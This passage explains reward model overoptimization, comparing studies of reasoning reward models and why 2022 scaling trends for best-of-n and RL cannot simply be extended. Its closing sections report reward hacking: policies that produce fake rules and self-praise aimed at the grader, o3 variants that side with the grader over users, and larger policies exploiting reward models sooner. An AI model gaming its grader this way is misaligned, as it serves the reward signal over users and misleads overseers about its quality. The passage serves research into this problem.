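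Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning had the opposite effect. Their reasoning proxies were more accurate than the others at every size, but gave a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons, by 126 Elo points on average across all eight. Ratings also fell further after the peak, by an average of 130 points instead of 60. Size also helped less reliably, as the 14-billion-parameter reasoning proxy peaked at 1451, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter one at 1507.

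More training could make a reasoning proxy more accurate but worse for training a policy. One proxy produced a better policy after 250 training steps, when it was 79.2% accurate, than after 300 steps, when it was 82.3% accurate.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning proxies by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of the gold model's reasoning, and the proxies that Liu and colleagues trained that way also led to overoptimization. The choice of gold reward model could matter too. In the creative writing study, it judged without reasoning, which may have favored proxies that did the same. When the team used a different 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it picked those from the non-reasoning proxies in 42 pairs, close to an even split.

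Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. If a prompt and response total 500 tokens, 1,000 tokens of reasoning triple the number that the reward model has to process. That takes about as much arithmetic as tripling the model's size, and generating tokens one at a time is slower than reading them all at once. Liu and colleagues used as many processors for their reasoning reward models as for training the policy.

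### Why the 2022 trend can't simply be extended

Gao and colleagues found that, for best-of-n, α and β change roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. The line for β slopes downward and eventually reaches zero, which limits how far a developer can extend these lines to reward models with 70 billion parameters or more. When β is zero, the best-of-n formula becomes R = αd, which has no peak. For still larger proxies, β would be negative, and the gold score would rise faster and faster as optimization continued.

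If gold scores are normally distributed, the formula can't hold at every d with a negative β, because no policy can gain more than about 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d. With α = 1 and β = −0.04, the formula exceeds this limit beyond about 107 nats. The same limit stops α from rising forever, so the trend lines for α and β must both bend at some point. The 2022 data aren't enough to tell where.

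The next table shows how much this matters, using invented coefficients. It fixes α at 1 and lowers β from 0.20 for a 3-million-parameter proxy to 0.08 for one with 3 billion. With each tenfold increase in size, β falls by the same amount in one version and by the same percentage in the other.

| Proxy parameters | β, equal amounts | Peak height | β, equal percentages | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
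| 3 million | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 3 billion | 0.08 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 3.13 |
| 30 billion | 0.04 | 6.25 | 0.059 | 4.24 |
| 300 billion | 0 | No peak | 0.043 | 5.76 |

Between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, the two versions of β never differ by more than 0.014, so distinguishing them would require very precise measurements. At 30 billion parameters, their predictions for the peak height differ by almost half. Their predictions for ordinary amounts of optimization differ much less. At n = 1,000, the two versions predict gold scores of 2.19 and 2.08 for the 30-billion-parameter proxy.

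For reinforcement learning, the predictions become extreme while β is still well above zero. If β keeps falling by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in size, as in the earlier example, the predicted peak moves from 41 nats at 3 billion parameters to about 400 at 300 billion and 3,000 at 3 trillion.

A 70-billion-parameter proxy would be far larger than the 2022 gold reward model, so β might approach zero only because the proxy had learned to reproduce the gold model's scores. Extending the trend properly would require much larger gold reward models and gold scores measured against KL distance. Liu and colleagues had a large gold model but plotted their results against training step, and Raychev and colleagues considered their KL measurements too uncertain to fit.

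Gao and colleagues also warned that the trends might break down, perhaps abruptly, once policies could actively manipulate the reward model, which they didn't think their own policies were capable enough to do. The fake rules and self-praise that Liu and colleagues found are an early case of text aimed at the grader instead of the user, and the gold score did change abruptly when the policy discovered them. The policy needn't have intended this, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning sided more with the grader.

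Larger policies may also exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect in 2022, but they compared only two policy sizes and measured the peak by KL distance rather than training steps. The larger policies in the newer study may just have moved further with each step. If larger policies do exploit a reward model at a shorter KL distance, developers who enlarge the policy along with the reward model will lose part of the larger reward model's benefit.
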